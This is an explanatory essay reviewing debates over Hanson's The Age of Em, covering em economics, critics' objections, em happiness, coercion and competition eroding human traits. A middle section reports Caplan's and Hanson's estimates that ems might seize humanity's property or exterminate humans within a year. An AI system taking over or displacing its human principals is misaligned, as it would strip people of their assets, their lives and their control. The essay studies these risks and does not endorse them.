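The objection that such an economy would be bad in itself is mostly about suffering. Bostrom thinks a future Malthusian state could be far worse than the one most humans lived in before industrialization. He adds in a note that the outcome might be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased, though moral theories disagree about why. The objection about suffering would not apply to a world without consciousness.

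Such a world would still be a waste. In a 2009 essay on the future of humanity, Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of our potential as an existential disaster, alongside extinction. The 2004 essay shows how this could happen without anybody dying. Bostrom calls beings "eudaemonic agents" if they remain conscious and pursue activities valuable in themselves, such as friendship, art and sport. More efficient competitors might drive these agents to extinction, or might leave their numbers undiminished but take nearly all the remaining space, sunlight and matter. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because those resources could have supported far more eudaemonic agents.

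Bostrom doesn't object to mindless machines as such. Unfeeling robots that created new wealth could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources than they would otherwise have had, even if the robots owned most of the economy.

The charge of waste holds only if a better future was achievable, however dull or crowded the em world turns out to be. Someone who thinks a much better future was possible could regret the em world even while judging it good overall.

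Bostrom's worry about permanence is the one most closely tied to his uncertainty. He writes that there would be great option value in arranging for somebody or something to be able to step in if events moved towards dystopia. Option value is the value of being able to change course later, once you know more. Suppose an em era is equally likely to be worth 100 or minus 100, so that its average value is zero. If somebody could shut down the bad version and bring its value up to zero, the average would rise to 50. If the bad version had only a 10% chance, the same power would add 10. So the less sure we are that an em economy would go well, the more valuable it is to be able to stop it.

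He also suggests an escape hatch for the ems themselves, which would let them choose death if life became permanently worse than not existing.

It is unclear who could intervene in a multipolar world. A country that sacrificed output to protect its ems would fall behind the others, so Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton could steer evolution. One commenter on *Superintelligence 17* expected multipolar futures to be either very good or very bad, and thought it unlikely that any oversight would survive to intervene.

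Still, Bostrom allows that a multipolar world might not last. After a second technological breakthrough, one power might get far enough ahead to take control, or rival powers might unite by treaty. The negotiators, human or machine, might be much more capable than we are, and their treaty could protect ems from abuse. It could also guarantee everyone a decent standard of living, although Bostrom notes that this would require some form of population control.

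## Did reviewers of The Age of Em find its forecast credible?

Reviewers mostly enjoyed *The Age of Em*, but several didn't believe its forecast. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* called the book fascinating. Seth Baum's *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), its first academic review, called it by far the most detailed description of an em world available, in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Baum on Age of Em*. The political scientist Henry Farrell also enjoyed the book, but he wrote in Washington Monthly that he agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that its future won't happen. In the *Guardian*, Steven Poole called that future horrific for everyone involved.

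### Would artificial intelligence come first?

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving before artificial intelligence (AI) that could do the same work for less. Alexander highly recommended the book but thought its case that ems would come first was weak. Hanson granted that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, sooner than the century or so he allowed for ems. He gave more weight to experienced researchers' informal estimates that their own fields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander reports Hanson's conclusion as at least 400 years.

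Alexander thought Hanson was applying a double standard. Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, but as far as Alexander could tell, he hadn't asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning would be ready. He had relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists. Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as the world grew richer and spent more on it. Hanson says in the book that extra funding usually produces much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it was about government funding of crop research.

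Alexander also expected engineers to build minds before they managed to copy brains, because earlier engineers had built cars without imitating muscles and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. In 2016 AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while the team behind the leading project to simulate a nematode worm was reluctant to claim that its model behaved much like the animal.

Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly every claim within the book's main focus, which is what would happen if ems arrived. This overstates Alexander's agreement, because Alexander expected employers to drug and modify ems until they were barely human.

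Other readers doubted the premise for different reasons. Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, was least sure of the assumptions that imply human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Mark Bahner, a commenter on Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would emulate a brain that would demand the minimum wage. He would rather build a better version of IBM's Watson, which has no feelings. Another Econlib commenter, Tom West, couldn't imagine scientists emulating a whole brain without learning enough to remove its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working.

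Ten years later, Alexander looks right that AI would come before ems. AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work, including programming, one of the professions Hanson expected the first ems to come from. That is very hard to square with a forecast of at least two more centuries. Brain emulation has meanwhile advanced only from the worm to the fruit fly. AI might well speed up emulation research, but ems would then arrive in an economy that already had AI workers. Even in 2018, Hanson claimed only that his scenario had at least a 5% chance.

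Some of the forecast could still hold. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom, thought Hanson had spent too little effort defending the premise. But in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* on aleph.se, he argues that the economics is fairly robust. If money can buy more workers almost as directly as it buys machines, the economy should grow radically, whether the workers are ems or AI. This argument doesn't extend to Hanson's predictions about clans, marriage and religion, which he infers from research on humans.

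### How much detail can a forecast support?

Hanson put the chance that his exact scenario would happen at much less than one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. The 30% and 10% figures are consistent if the assumptions have about a one-in-three chance of holding and the analysis is useless otherwise.

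The host of the Singularity Weblog podcast, who interviewed Hanson in October 2016, called The Age of Em the "best worst book" he had read in a long while. He hoped the scenario was as unlikely as Hanson's estimate of one in a thousand. That figure is Hanson's estimate of the chance that every detail comes true together, not of the chance of an em economy.

Sandberg describes a related trap, the conjunction fallacy, in which each added detail makes a story more compelling and also less likely. Suppose Hanson made 100 independent forecasts, each 90% likely. The chance that all of them came true would be about 1 in 40,000, but about 90 should still come true. So the amount of detail isn't a fault in itself, as long as readers judge each forecast separately.

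Alexander found it weird that anyone would try to predict the far future in such detail, and pointed to two pages on the swear words that ems might use, though he didn't accuse Hanson of explicit overconfidence. As evidence that long-range forecasting works, Hanson cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book whose forecasts were 80% correct about computing and communications and 50% correct about other technology. He also cites a set of 1,000 technology forecasts that did better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. Alexander objected that nearly all such examples cover only 10 to 30 years, and that most are simple numerical estimates.

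The exception is an article from 1900 in which John Watkins tried to describe life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected cameras that could send pictures across the world, but also strawberries as large as apples and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander marked generously, giving credit for the prediction that Americans would grow two inches taller even though Watkins put their life expectancy at fifty in the same sentence.

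Eight out of 28 is 29%, close to Hanson's 30%, but the two numbers measure different things, and "usefully informed" is a looser standard than "somewhat correct". It matters more which predictions came true. Alexander noticed that Watkins was generally right when he predicted that people would have a technology slightly beyond what existed. Much of Hanson's book is about institutions and customs, and Watkins is little help as a precedent there.

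Alexander also thought Hanson and Watkins relied too much on efficiency to predict the future. Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions, and Watkins predicted that three letters would disappear from the alphabet because they were inefficient. Farrell makes the same complaint more generally. Firms come to resemble each other, but he thinks politics and a preference for dealing with similar people explain this at least as well as efficiency does. He thinks social scientists should identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures instead of making specific predictions.

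Poole went further and said that nobody can study the future. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that people build theories precisely to infer things where they have no data. Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, agreed with Hanson that trying to study the future is worthwhile but found the details "(amply) debatable".

Even if its specific predictions fail, the book might still be useful in the way good science fiction is. Farrell saw hardly any difference between the book and good science fiction, and said this was why he got value from it. As a rival picture, he recommended Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which those who create emulated minds can also reshape and break them, producing huge hierarchies of exploitation. In *Book Reviews*, for the science-fiction magazine *Interzone*, Tony Lee (2017) complained that the book struggles to deny its obviously science-fictional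 content, but admired the depth of its speculation. The novelists David Brin and Vernor Vinge each wrote about the book for the magazine *Cryonics*, according to *Media about The Age of Em*.

### Would enough people agree to it?

Poole wrote that if someone announced they would upload his mind and then destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder. The first ems would have human minds, so he thought they might react the same way, in which case many of the book's stranger social developments wouldn't happen. Hanson answered that it takes only a few willing people out of billions to fill the em world, and that if there were only a few, each would earn trillions.

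The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made a milder version of this objection on the blog Computational Complexity (2016). He thought Hanson expected ems to be more rational than humans often are, and that ems might not want a short life and a long retirement. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replied that his claims about spurs relied less on rationality than on cultural adaptation.

These are reasonable answers, because copying means that an unusual minority can become the majority. But they make the forecast depend heavily on which minority employers choose. Many of Hanson's forecasts depend on this choice, so an error about it could make many of them wrong at once. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and friend, thought Hanson had made this error.

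### Caplan's robot-like ems

Caplan asked on Econlib why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thought that if employers did, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religiosity.

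Caplan (2016) also expected a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and humans would at first control which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. Caplan thinks employers usually have one selfish reason not to enslave workers, because they don't know how much each worker can do. If they set the quota too high, they punish people who are doing their best. With ems, they could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what the copies achieved, and hold every later copy to that standard.

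Hanson replied that most people in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. He compared ems to the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan said the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit. He gave the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

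The example shows that people can do difficult work under terror, but one case can't show that terror usually gets more work out of them. Hanson also argued, in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans will destroy the brain, either the first people scanned expect their ems to be treated well or somebody is killing them against their will. McCluskey raised a practical difficulty in the comments under Caplan's post. An owner who checked on fast ems once a day would leave them alone for about three years of their own time, which is more like sending a ship on a long voyage than running a plantation.

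In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to judge the whole book by granting his scenario, setting their values aside, and comparing his hundreds of forecasts with what standard academic theories imply. He also asked Caplan where he would rank him among tenured social scientists who had attempted the same task. Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson was at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for the number of forecasts. He thought at least 90% of the details were wrong, because no standard theory implies whom people would emulate.

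Hanson couldn't see why personality would matter so much. He thought low wages, city size, the use of spurs and career length would follow whether or not ems were docile. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Caplan agreed, for example, that firms could spread quickly by copying whole teams. He doubted that em cities would grow enormous, since telecommuting hasn't had much effect of that kind so far. He also saw no reason for ems to form clans, because they would belong to their owners' teams.

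Hanson went through the same particulars and counted 63% wrong. Half of those came from Caplan's picture of ems as literal robots who have no human personality and never disagree with each other. Without that picture, objections remain to about a third of the claims. Five pages are a small sample, and this is one critic's opinion rather than a check against events. Still, Hanson seems right that much of the book doesn't depend on how docile ems are.

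### Growth and its bottlenecks

Caplan called the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". The obstacles he pointed to were zoning, scarce natural resources, and any crucial tasks that slow humans would have to do because ems turned out to be bad at them. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, twice that growth rate would double it about every seven and a half years, which is 90 times slower than Hanson assumes.

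Hanson said that one could have made the same argument before farming or before industry, and growth jumped both times. His book is mainly about what happens once people have overcome the obstacles. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming new obstacles faster and faster. Even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

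Odds of one in a million seem far too confident for an economy that could manufacture its own skilled workers, since no growth economist has ever observed one. But Caplan has a good case against using one month as the working figure for doubling time, because slower growth would change much of the book even if ems were exactly as Hanson imagines them.

### Are biological humans missing from the book?

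Hanson says early in the book that he will leave aside whether ems are conscious and ask what their society would be like. Caplan thinks he only pretends to leave the question aside, because he calls ems our descendants and, by Caplan's estimate, gives biological humans about 2% of the book. Caplan thinks someone truly agnostic would have given them half. He doubts that ems would be conscious or feel anything, so he would consider a world of enslaved ems and fabulously rich humans a great outcome.

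Hanson said these complaints were about language and emphasis. He argued that nobody would want to read a book that replaced "people" with "machines that act like humans" throughout, and that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found that last claim bizarre, since on Hanson's account biological humans become very wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and politics.

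Caplan is right that the wealth is a big event. But if the era lasts only a year or two, few couples would have time for more than one child, and their religion and politics might hardly have begun to change. The omission also doesn't make any forecast about ems false.

Caplan also objected to Hanson's vocabulary. Hanson writes that humans will be marginalised and robots will dominate the world, yet humans own most of the assets at first. Caplan asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. Hanson said he had borrowed the words from people in his audiences, who disliked no longer being at the centre of the action even when they understood they could own most of it.

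### Caplan's three questions

It is less certain that humans would keep those assets, or even survive. Caplan argued on Econlib that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, so many generations would pass in a calendar year that the yearly risk would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, which would last only ten years each at Hanson's typical em speed of 1,000 times human. Generations of 25 years would give a yearly risk of 18%, which would still be alarming.

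Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

In June, Caplan had already asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) to rate three situations from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson objected that his values were irrelevant to the book's quality, but answered. Because Caplan mentioned extinction in the last question, Hanson assumed he was asking about the value of the entire future and reinterpreted the scale to run from the worst case to the best.

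| Caplan's question | How Hanson read it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without ems or any other AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The Age of Em as Hanson describes it | Civilisation reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within a year | The same, except that biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

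Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that this was what he had expected and feared. He accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Caplan thought it would be the greatest disaster in history, and that no number of ems could make up for it. He wasn't at all worried that it would happen, though, because he expected ems to be docile.

Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he thinks it is. He also said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who believe that a creature must be made of the right atoms to be conscious and have moral value.

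Hanson's defence is consistent, but he still rates a future with ems and no surviving humans far above one in which humans carry on alone, by 4.9 to 2, which is what shocked Caplan. Someone who shares Caplan's doubts about em consciousness would have to reverse that order. Hanson usually refuses to say whether he likes the em world. These ratings are a partial exception, although the 5 covers both the em era and everything that might come after it.

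### What hostile reviewers accepted

Caplan disputed more of the book than anyone else, but he accepted its account of wages. In Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but says it finally works once we can copy minds like software. When he checked the five pages, he also agreed that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems, and that those without assets, charity or government support would probably starve.

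Alexander thought Hanson had strong arguments that our descendants might be poorer, shorter-lived and less open-minded than we are. He also accepted Hanson's argument that ordinary humans could live on their investments, at least for a while. Fortnow wasn't sure he would like to be part of the em world but found it fascinating. In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), Ariel Conn thought that people who lived through the change would probably come to see ems as a positive step. She still wanted readers to ask whether this was the future they wanted, and whether they could stop it.

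When these critics disagreed with Hanson about the ems themselves, they usually expected something worse. Caplan predicted docile slaves and Alexander predicted drugged ones, while Farrell suspected the future would look more like Rajaniemi's hierarchies than Hanson's markets. All three could accept that copying makes labour cheap and still doubt that the workers would be the recognisable, fairly contented people Hanson describes.

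## Would emulations be happy in their work?

Someone could expect ems to love their jobs and still find their world appalling. To predict how ems would feel at work, Bostrom asks which mood would make the most money for an em's owner, while Hanson mostly asks what sort of people employers would copy.

### Mood as a business decision

Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again. Bostrom warns against assuming that an em would feel the same, because its owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. An em might be miserable or cheerful whatever its surroundings, depending on which mood made it most productive in its job.

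A small difference in productivity might decide whether ems are happy in their work. Suppose an em lawyer costs $100 a year to run and brings in $106. If the same lawyer did 2% more work when slightly anxious, the anxious version would bring in about $108, and the owner's profit would rise by about a third. Rival firms would have to use the anxious version too, or lose business to firms that did. The same would be true of a slightly more cheerful version if cheerfulness raised output instead.

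Surveys suggest that people today are fairly happy. Most people worldwide call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies that ask how often people have recently felt good and bad emotions find a net balance of about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. Bostrom thinks it is risky to extrapolate from these figures to ems. Ems might work much harder than we do, but they might also be free from illness, aches and hunger. He thinks even these differences are largely irrelevant, because owners could set ems' moods directly.

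The figures also describe people's lives in general, which are probably happier than their working hours. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) report in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* that work is one of the unhappiest things people do in countries like the United States and Britain. When they asked sales staff at the phone company British Telecom (BT) each week how happy they felt, the most common answer was the unhappiest of the five options.

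### Is cheerfulness left over from the savanna?

A subtler argument from today's happiness is that if people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness was presumably useful to human minds and might be useful to human-like minds in future. Bostrom replies that a mood useful to hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may not be useful to modified ems in virtual reality.

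Bostrom suggests one way this could happen. Cheerful people seem healthy, well regarded and confident about their future. If this made them more popular, evolution may have made us more cheerful than we need to be just to get things done. The extra cheerfulness would survive in an em economy only if it were still useful as a signal. Bostrom offers this explanation of cheerfulness only as a possibility.

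He adds that happy minds might use more energy or be more prone to flights of fancy that most employers don't want, so he thinks sullen or anxious workers might do better. In his treadmill passage, a runner gasps for air on a steep incline and wishes never to have been born. The runner's next break is more than 49 years away and will also be the runner's death.

Bostrom's treadmill is a poor picture of the em economy Hanson describes, because people who work without breaks get worse at their jobs. An owner would do better to replace a tired em with a fresh copy. But a spur that will end in an hour doesn't need to save strength for later, so an owner might push it to work harder than anyone could all day. Thousands of spurs could each work briefly under the conditions Bostrom describes.

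Bostrom grants that joyful eagerness might instead be the most productive mood, and he sees no compelling reason to expect one answer over the other.

### Copying people who already like to work

Hanson is optimistic mainly because he thinks productive people are happier. His book's website gives this as the reason he expects many ems to find their lives worth living. Employers who copied only the most productive people would get many happy workers without selecting for happiness or adjusting an em's mood. Hanson expects these people to be agreeable and not very neurotic, meaning less prone than most of us to worry and low spirits. Most ems would also have many decades of experience, and people tend to become less neurotic as they age.

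If employers select workers for productivity, how happy those workers are will depend on how closely happiness correlates with productivity. Hanson's 1,000 copied humans would be about one in ten million people. If productivity follows a bell curve, the least productive of them would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The table shows how happy we should expect that person to be for several invented correlations, assuming happiness also follows a bell curve.

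| Correlation between productivity and happiness | Expected happiness | Chance of being less happy than the average human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 standard deviations above average | 30% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 standard deviations above average | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 standard deviations above average | about 0.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the typical em founder happier than most people. But about 300 of the 1,000 would still be gloomier than average, and if a few of them were best at the most common jobs, most ems could be gloomy.

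Applying the table to ems also assumes that whatever makes productive people happy would remain after they were copied. Some of them may be happy because they earn more than others or because others admire them. An em would work among millions of equally talented ems who earn about the same, so it might lose that kind of happiness. Happiness that comes from an even temperament would be more likely to survive copying.

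In a passage for the revised edition of *The Age of Em*, Hanson distinguishes happiness from meaning. People with more struggles and stress tend to find more meaning in their lives but are less happy. He notes that high earners today tend to have more of both, but his "weak guess" is that productivity goes more with meaning than with happiness. If so, ems would have more struggles than we do and would less often get what they want. Most ems could then sincerely say that it is good to be an em, as the book's website predicts, even if their hour-to-hour mood, which Bostrom calls hedonic tone, was only moderately cheerful.

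If nobody can redesign em minds, as Hanson assumes, then nobody could build a worker with no moods at all, but owners might still be able to change an em's mood. Psychiatrists already alter moods with drugs, although nobody fully understands how the brain produces moods. Some of the mind tweaks Hanson allows for could easily be of this kind.

Hanson has another reason to expect owners to leave most of the mind alone. Replying to Alexander, he argues that our habits and mental faculties exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. A wandering mind, for instance, can notice hidden problems. Bostrom would object that this again relies on what was useful in the past, but Hanson can also point to modern office workers, whose jobs are much closer to an em's than hunting and gathering was.

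Finally, Hanson pointed out in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that ems need not feel hunger, pain or cold. One participant replied that removing these would bring a fixed benefit, and that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. Another thought that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting, but said they could still be luxurious. That seems right, although comfort can remove a cause of misery without making ems enjoy their work.

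### Do happier people get more done?

Researchers have studied mood and productivity for nearly a century, with inconsistent results. It is hard to tell whether happiness makes people work better, whether good work makes them happy, or whether something else causes both. The most useful studies are therefore those in which mood changed for reasons unrelated to the work.

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, made randomly chosen people happier, for example by showing them a comedy clip or giving them chocolate and fruit, and then paid them by results for a mathematical task. The happier people were about 12% more productive, getting through more of the task with the same accuracy. In a fourth study, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and less productive.

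These were short tasks in a laboratory. The BT study followed people in a real job for six months and used the weather in place of comedy clips. Some of the company's 11 call centres had almost no windows, while others were largely glass. Gloomy weather lowered people's mood only where they could see it. It shouldn't have affected what customers wanted to buy, because each centre took calls from all over the country. When staff saw one standard deviation more bad weather than usual, their happiness fell by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their sales fell by about 2.5%.

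Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that one extra point of happiness raises sales by about 13%. Bellet and colleagues give the effect as roughly three extra sales a week for someone who usually makes 25, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than one to about six. When they ignored the weather and compared each person's happier and unhappier weeks, the effect was only about a tenth as large, at 1.4% per point. They think this method understates the effect, but even 1.4% would raise the em lawyer's annual profit from $6 to about $7.50, which might be enough for the happier version to take over the market.

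Happier staff made more sales mainly because they persuaded more of their callers to buy. The effect was strong when they sold bundles of products or renewed contracts, and negligible when they took routine orders. It also seemed stronger when customers were angry. In these jobs, cheerfulness seems to help people deal with other people, which is close to the use that Bostrom feared it might lose. Bellet and colleagues expect happiness to matter less in jobs with little social contact, and say it may even reduce output by distracting people.

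Another study of call-centre workers, *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. A better mood made workers *less* productive if their pay was mostly fixed, and this effect was weaker if their pay depended on performance. The workers recorded their mood daily. This study too used the weather to separate cause from effect, and a second test used the results of the local professional sports team.

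Pay doesn't obviously explain why the two studies reached different results, because the BT staff also earned a fixed hourly wage, with a possible bonus for meeting a target. Hanson does expect ems to have more performance-based pay than workers have today, so the harm that Coviello and colleagues found might be smaller for ems. Still, studies of such similar jobs reached different results on whether happiness helps or hurts productivity, so Bostrom is right that we don't know which mood would make ems most productive.

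### From call centres to ems

Even if every study of ordinary employees agreed, it would be hard to apply the result to ems. The BT workers rated their happiness at about 4 out of 10 on average. If each extra point added 12% to sales, raising them all to 10 would roughly double what they sold. But that estimate comes from changes of a fraction of a point on rainy days, and it may not hold for such a large increase. Sales might stop rising once happiness reached 6, or extremely happy workers might lose the motivation to answer calls.

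The BT study also compared people with themselves in other weeks, so it measured the effect of feeling better than usual. An owner who permanently raised an em's mood would change what was usual for it, and the benefit might fade. The studies also don't cover the kind of people Hanson expects employers to copy, who would already be among the most driven people alive and may not work any harder after watching a comedy clip.

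The findings might apply best to spurs, because an employer could act on them without altering a mind. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford a backup copy of themselves every five minutes. An employer could try out copies from many different moments, find the morning on which an em worked best, and start every spur from that morning. If that was a happy morning, most of the em's working copies would be happy, even if the em itself usually wasn't. But the employer could equally choose a morning of panic before a deadline, if the em worked best then.

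The result would also depend on what most spurs do. Lawyers and managers have to persuade people and solve new problems, so cheerfulness might well help them. If most spurs did short tasks by following precise instructions, the BT findings on routine orders would be a better guide, and they suggest cheerfulness would make little difference.

### Working in fear

An owner might also motivate an em by threatening it, and fear could get more work out of the em even if, other things being equal, it worked best in a good mood. In his reply to Hanson about the book, Caplan (2016) said he believed that torture would make today's most productive people more productive in the long run if they weren't free to quit. He dismissed the low output of Soviet and Nazi labour camps as irrelevant because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

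In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews some of the research on slavery and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He accepts that plantation slaves plausibly produced more when their owners threatened them with pain. But when slaves did complex work, their owners more often let them make their own decisions, rarely hurt them, and let them keep some of their earnings. Since most em jobs would be complex, he expects fear to suit only a few of them. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong.

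Other writing on slavery gives Caplan some support. The development economist Chris Blattman (2014) reports that violence works better when workers have very poor alternatives. An em whose owner could erase it at will would have about the worst alternatives imaginable. An article on the political science site Good Authority describes a correlation on one plantation between how often slaves were whipped and how much cotton they picked. The correlation alone can't show that whipping made slaves pick more, and picking cotton is simple and easy to measure.

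Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner who took all the earnings of the lawyer in the earlier example would gain only $6 a year and would still have to pay for supervision. But this shows only that owners would gain little by withholding pay. If fear made the lawyer 10% more productive, the lawyer would bring in over $10 more. Creating that fear might also take little punishment. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that an owner could raise one em under harsh punishment, copy it, and merely pretend that the punishments would continue. Every copy would remember pain that the owner had inflicted only once.

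In a later post, Caplan (2016) himself gives a reason why owners might not need to use fear. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable than rebellious ones because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, which is partly why he expects owners to copy docile people.

Docile workers aren't necessarily contented, though. Hanson found that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, so owners who selected for docility might fill the economy with anxious people. He thought this gave employers a reason to avoid docile workers, since neurotic people are less productive today. If he is right, employers who select for productivity would tend to get calmer workers than those who select for obedience.

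The end of American slavery shows how far output and welfare can diverge. According to a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, emancipation lowered output but brought gains equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in the country's productivity, because slavery had done so much harm to enslaved people. Slave owners could ignore that harm because it fell on somebody else, and the owner of a frightened em could ignore harm to the em for the same reason.

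## Would competition strip away leisure, love and consciousness?

An employer who can choose an em's mood may also be able to choose whether it falls in love, or how often its mind wanders from work. So an em could be content and still have lost most of what people value in a human life. Bostrom fears that competition might remove every trait that doesn't help an em compete, perhaps including consciousness. Alexander is fairly sure that it would remove most such traits. Hanson thinks that many human traits do help ems compete, at least at first.

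Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) illustrates the fear with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA, which carries a virus's genes, in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to build the virus's protein coat, so strands that lost the instructions for it could copy themselves faster, and they took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220.

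An em would have to earn the cost of its hardware as well as copy itself. The experiment is good evidence that selection can discard 95% of a genome once that part is no longer useful, but nobody knows how much of a human mind an em would need to do a job.

### Two scenarios from 2004

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes other modules to adopt the standard too. Uploads can then pay for modules to do their thinking. They might start with arithmetic, then add a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to inspect their goals and run their personal lives. Some uploads would rather think for themselves, but they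 are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource.

The economy might end up with single modules and vast networks of modules, but nothing like a person in between. Bostrom compares the modules to parts of a brain and the networks to companies. We don't think a surgeon wrongs anyone by removing a malfunctioning part of an epileptic's brain. We close companies without regret once they stop serving anybody, because a company doesn't feel anything itself. A world that contained only such things would be "an uninhabited society". Bostrom objects to it because nobody among the machines would benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

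In his other scenario, all-work-and-no-fun, the workers stay conscious but no longer joke, dance, play games or raise children, because none of this helps them compete. They only do repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Bostrom objects that their lives would contain very little worth having, even if they felt no pain. He grants in *Superintelligence* that people might call the result abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on their values.

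*Superintelligence* retells the outsourcing scenario almost unchanged. Bostrom adds that artificial minds might not need pleasure and pain if they calculated the value of each outcome instead. He now calls the uninhabited society a "Disneyland without children". He thinks it is most likely to come about with artificial intelligence, which could differ greatly from a human mind from the start, whereas ems could reach the same point only through many modifications.

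### Alexander's drugged workers

*Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* lists love, family, art and hobbies among the things that don't maximise output. Alexander imagines that agents in such an economy would have free will only as a formality, because any agent that strayed from the most profitable choice, even by occasionally giving up income for a principle, would soon go extinct. He warns that the essay descends into "total crackpottery", but this mostly applies to its later half, where new forms of life evolve out of patterns in the trading of tiny, mindless agents.

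Alexander's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* is more concrete, because it starts from the mind tweaks that Hanson allows in the book. Alexander quotes Hanson as saying that ems may try to suppress their sexuality, since they don't need sex to reproduce and it takes time and attention. Hanson says the effect might resemble castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, and that many of the most productive ems might accept it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that he could already suppress sexuality with enough Paxil, an antidepressant, and he expects ems to do it almost as soon as the em era begins.

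Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body, and its owner could restore it from a backup if something went wrong. Owners could also test each stimulant-like tweak on thousands of copies and confine it to the parts of the brain where it helped. Alexander sees no reason why an employer wouldn't keep every worker on such a tweak permanently. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's version, the employer would increase this em's dose rather than delete it.

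The last tweak is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. This now takes surgery, but in an em it would take a line of code. Ems who controlled their own reward centres would no longer need leisure to feel good, and they might not need work either, so an employer would have good reason to keep that control. Alexander thinks a worker in that position would be far worse off than a slave. Together with the stimulants, wireheading could produce people who never think, or want to think, about anything except the task in front of them.

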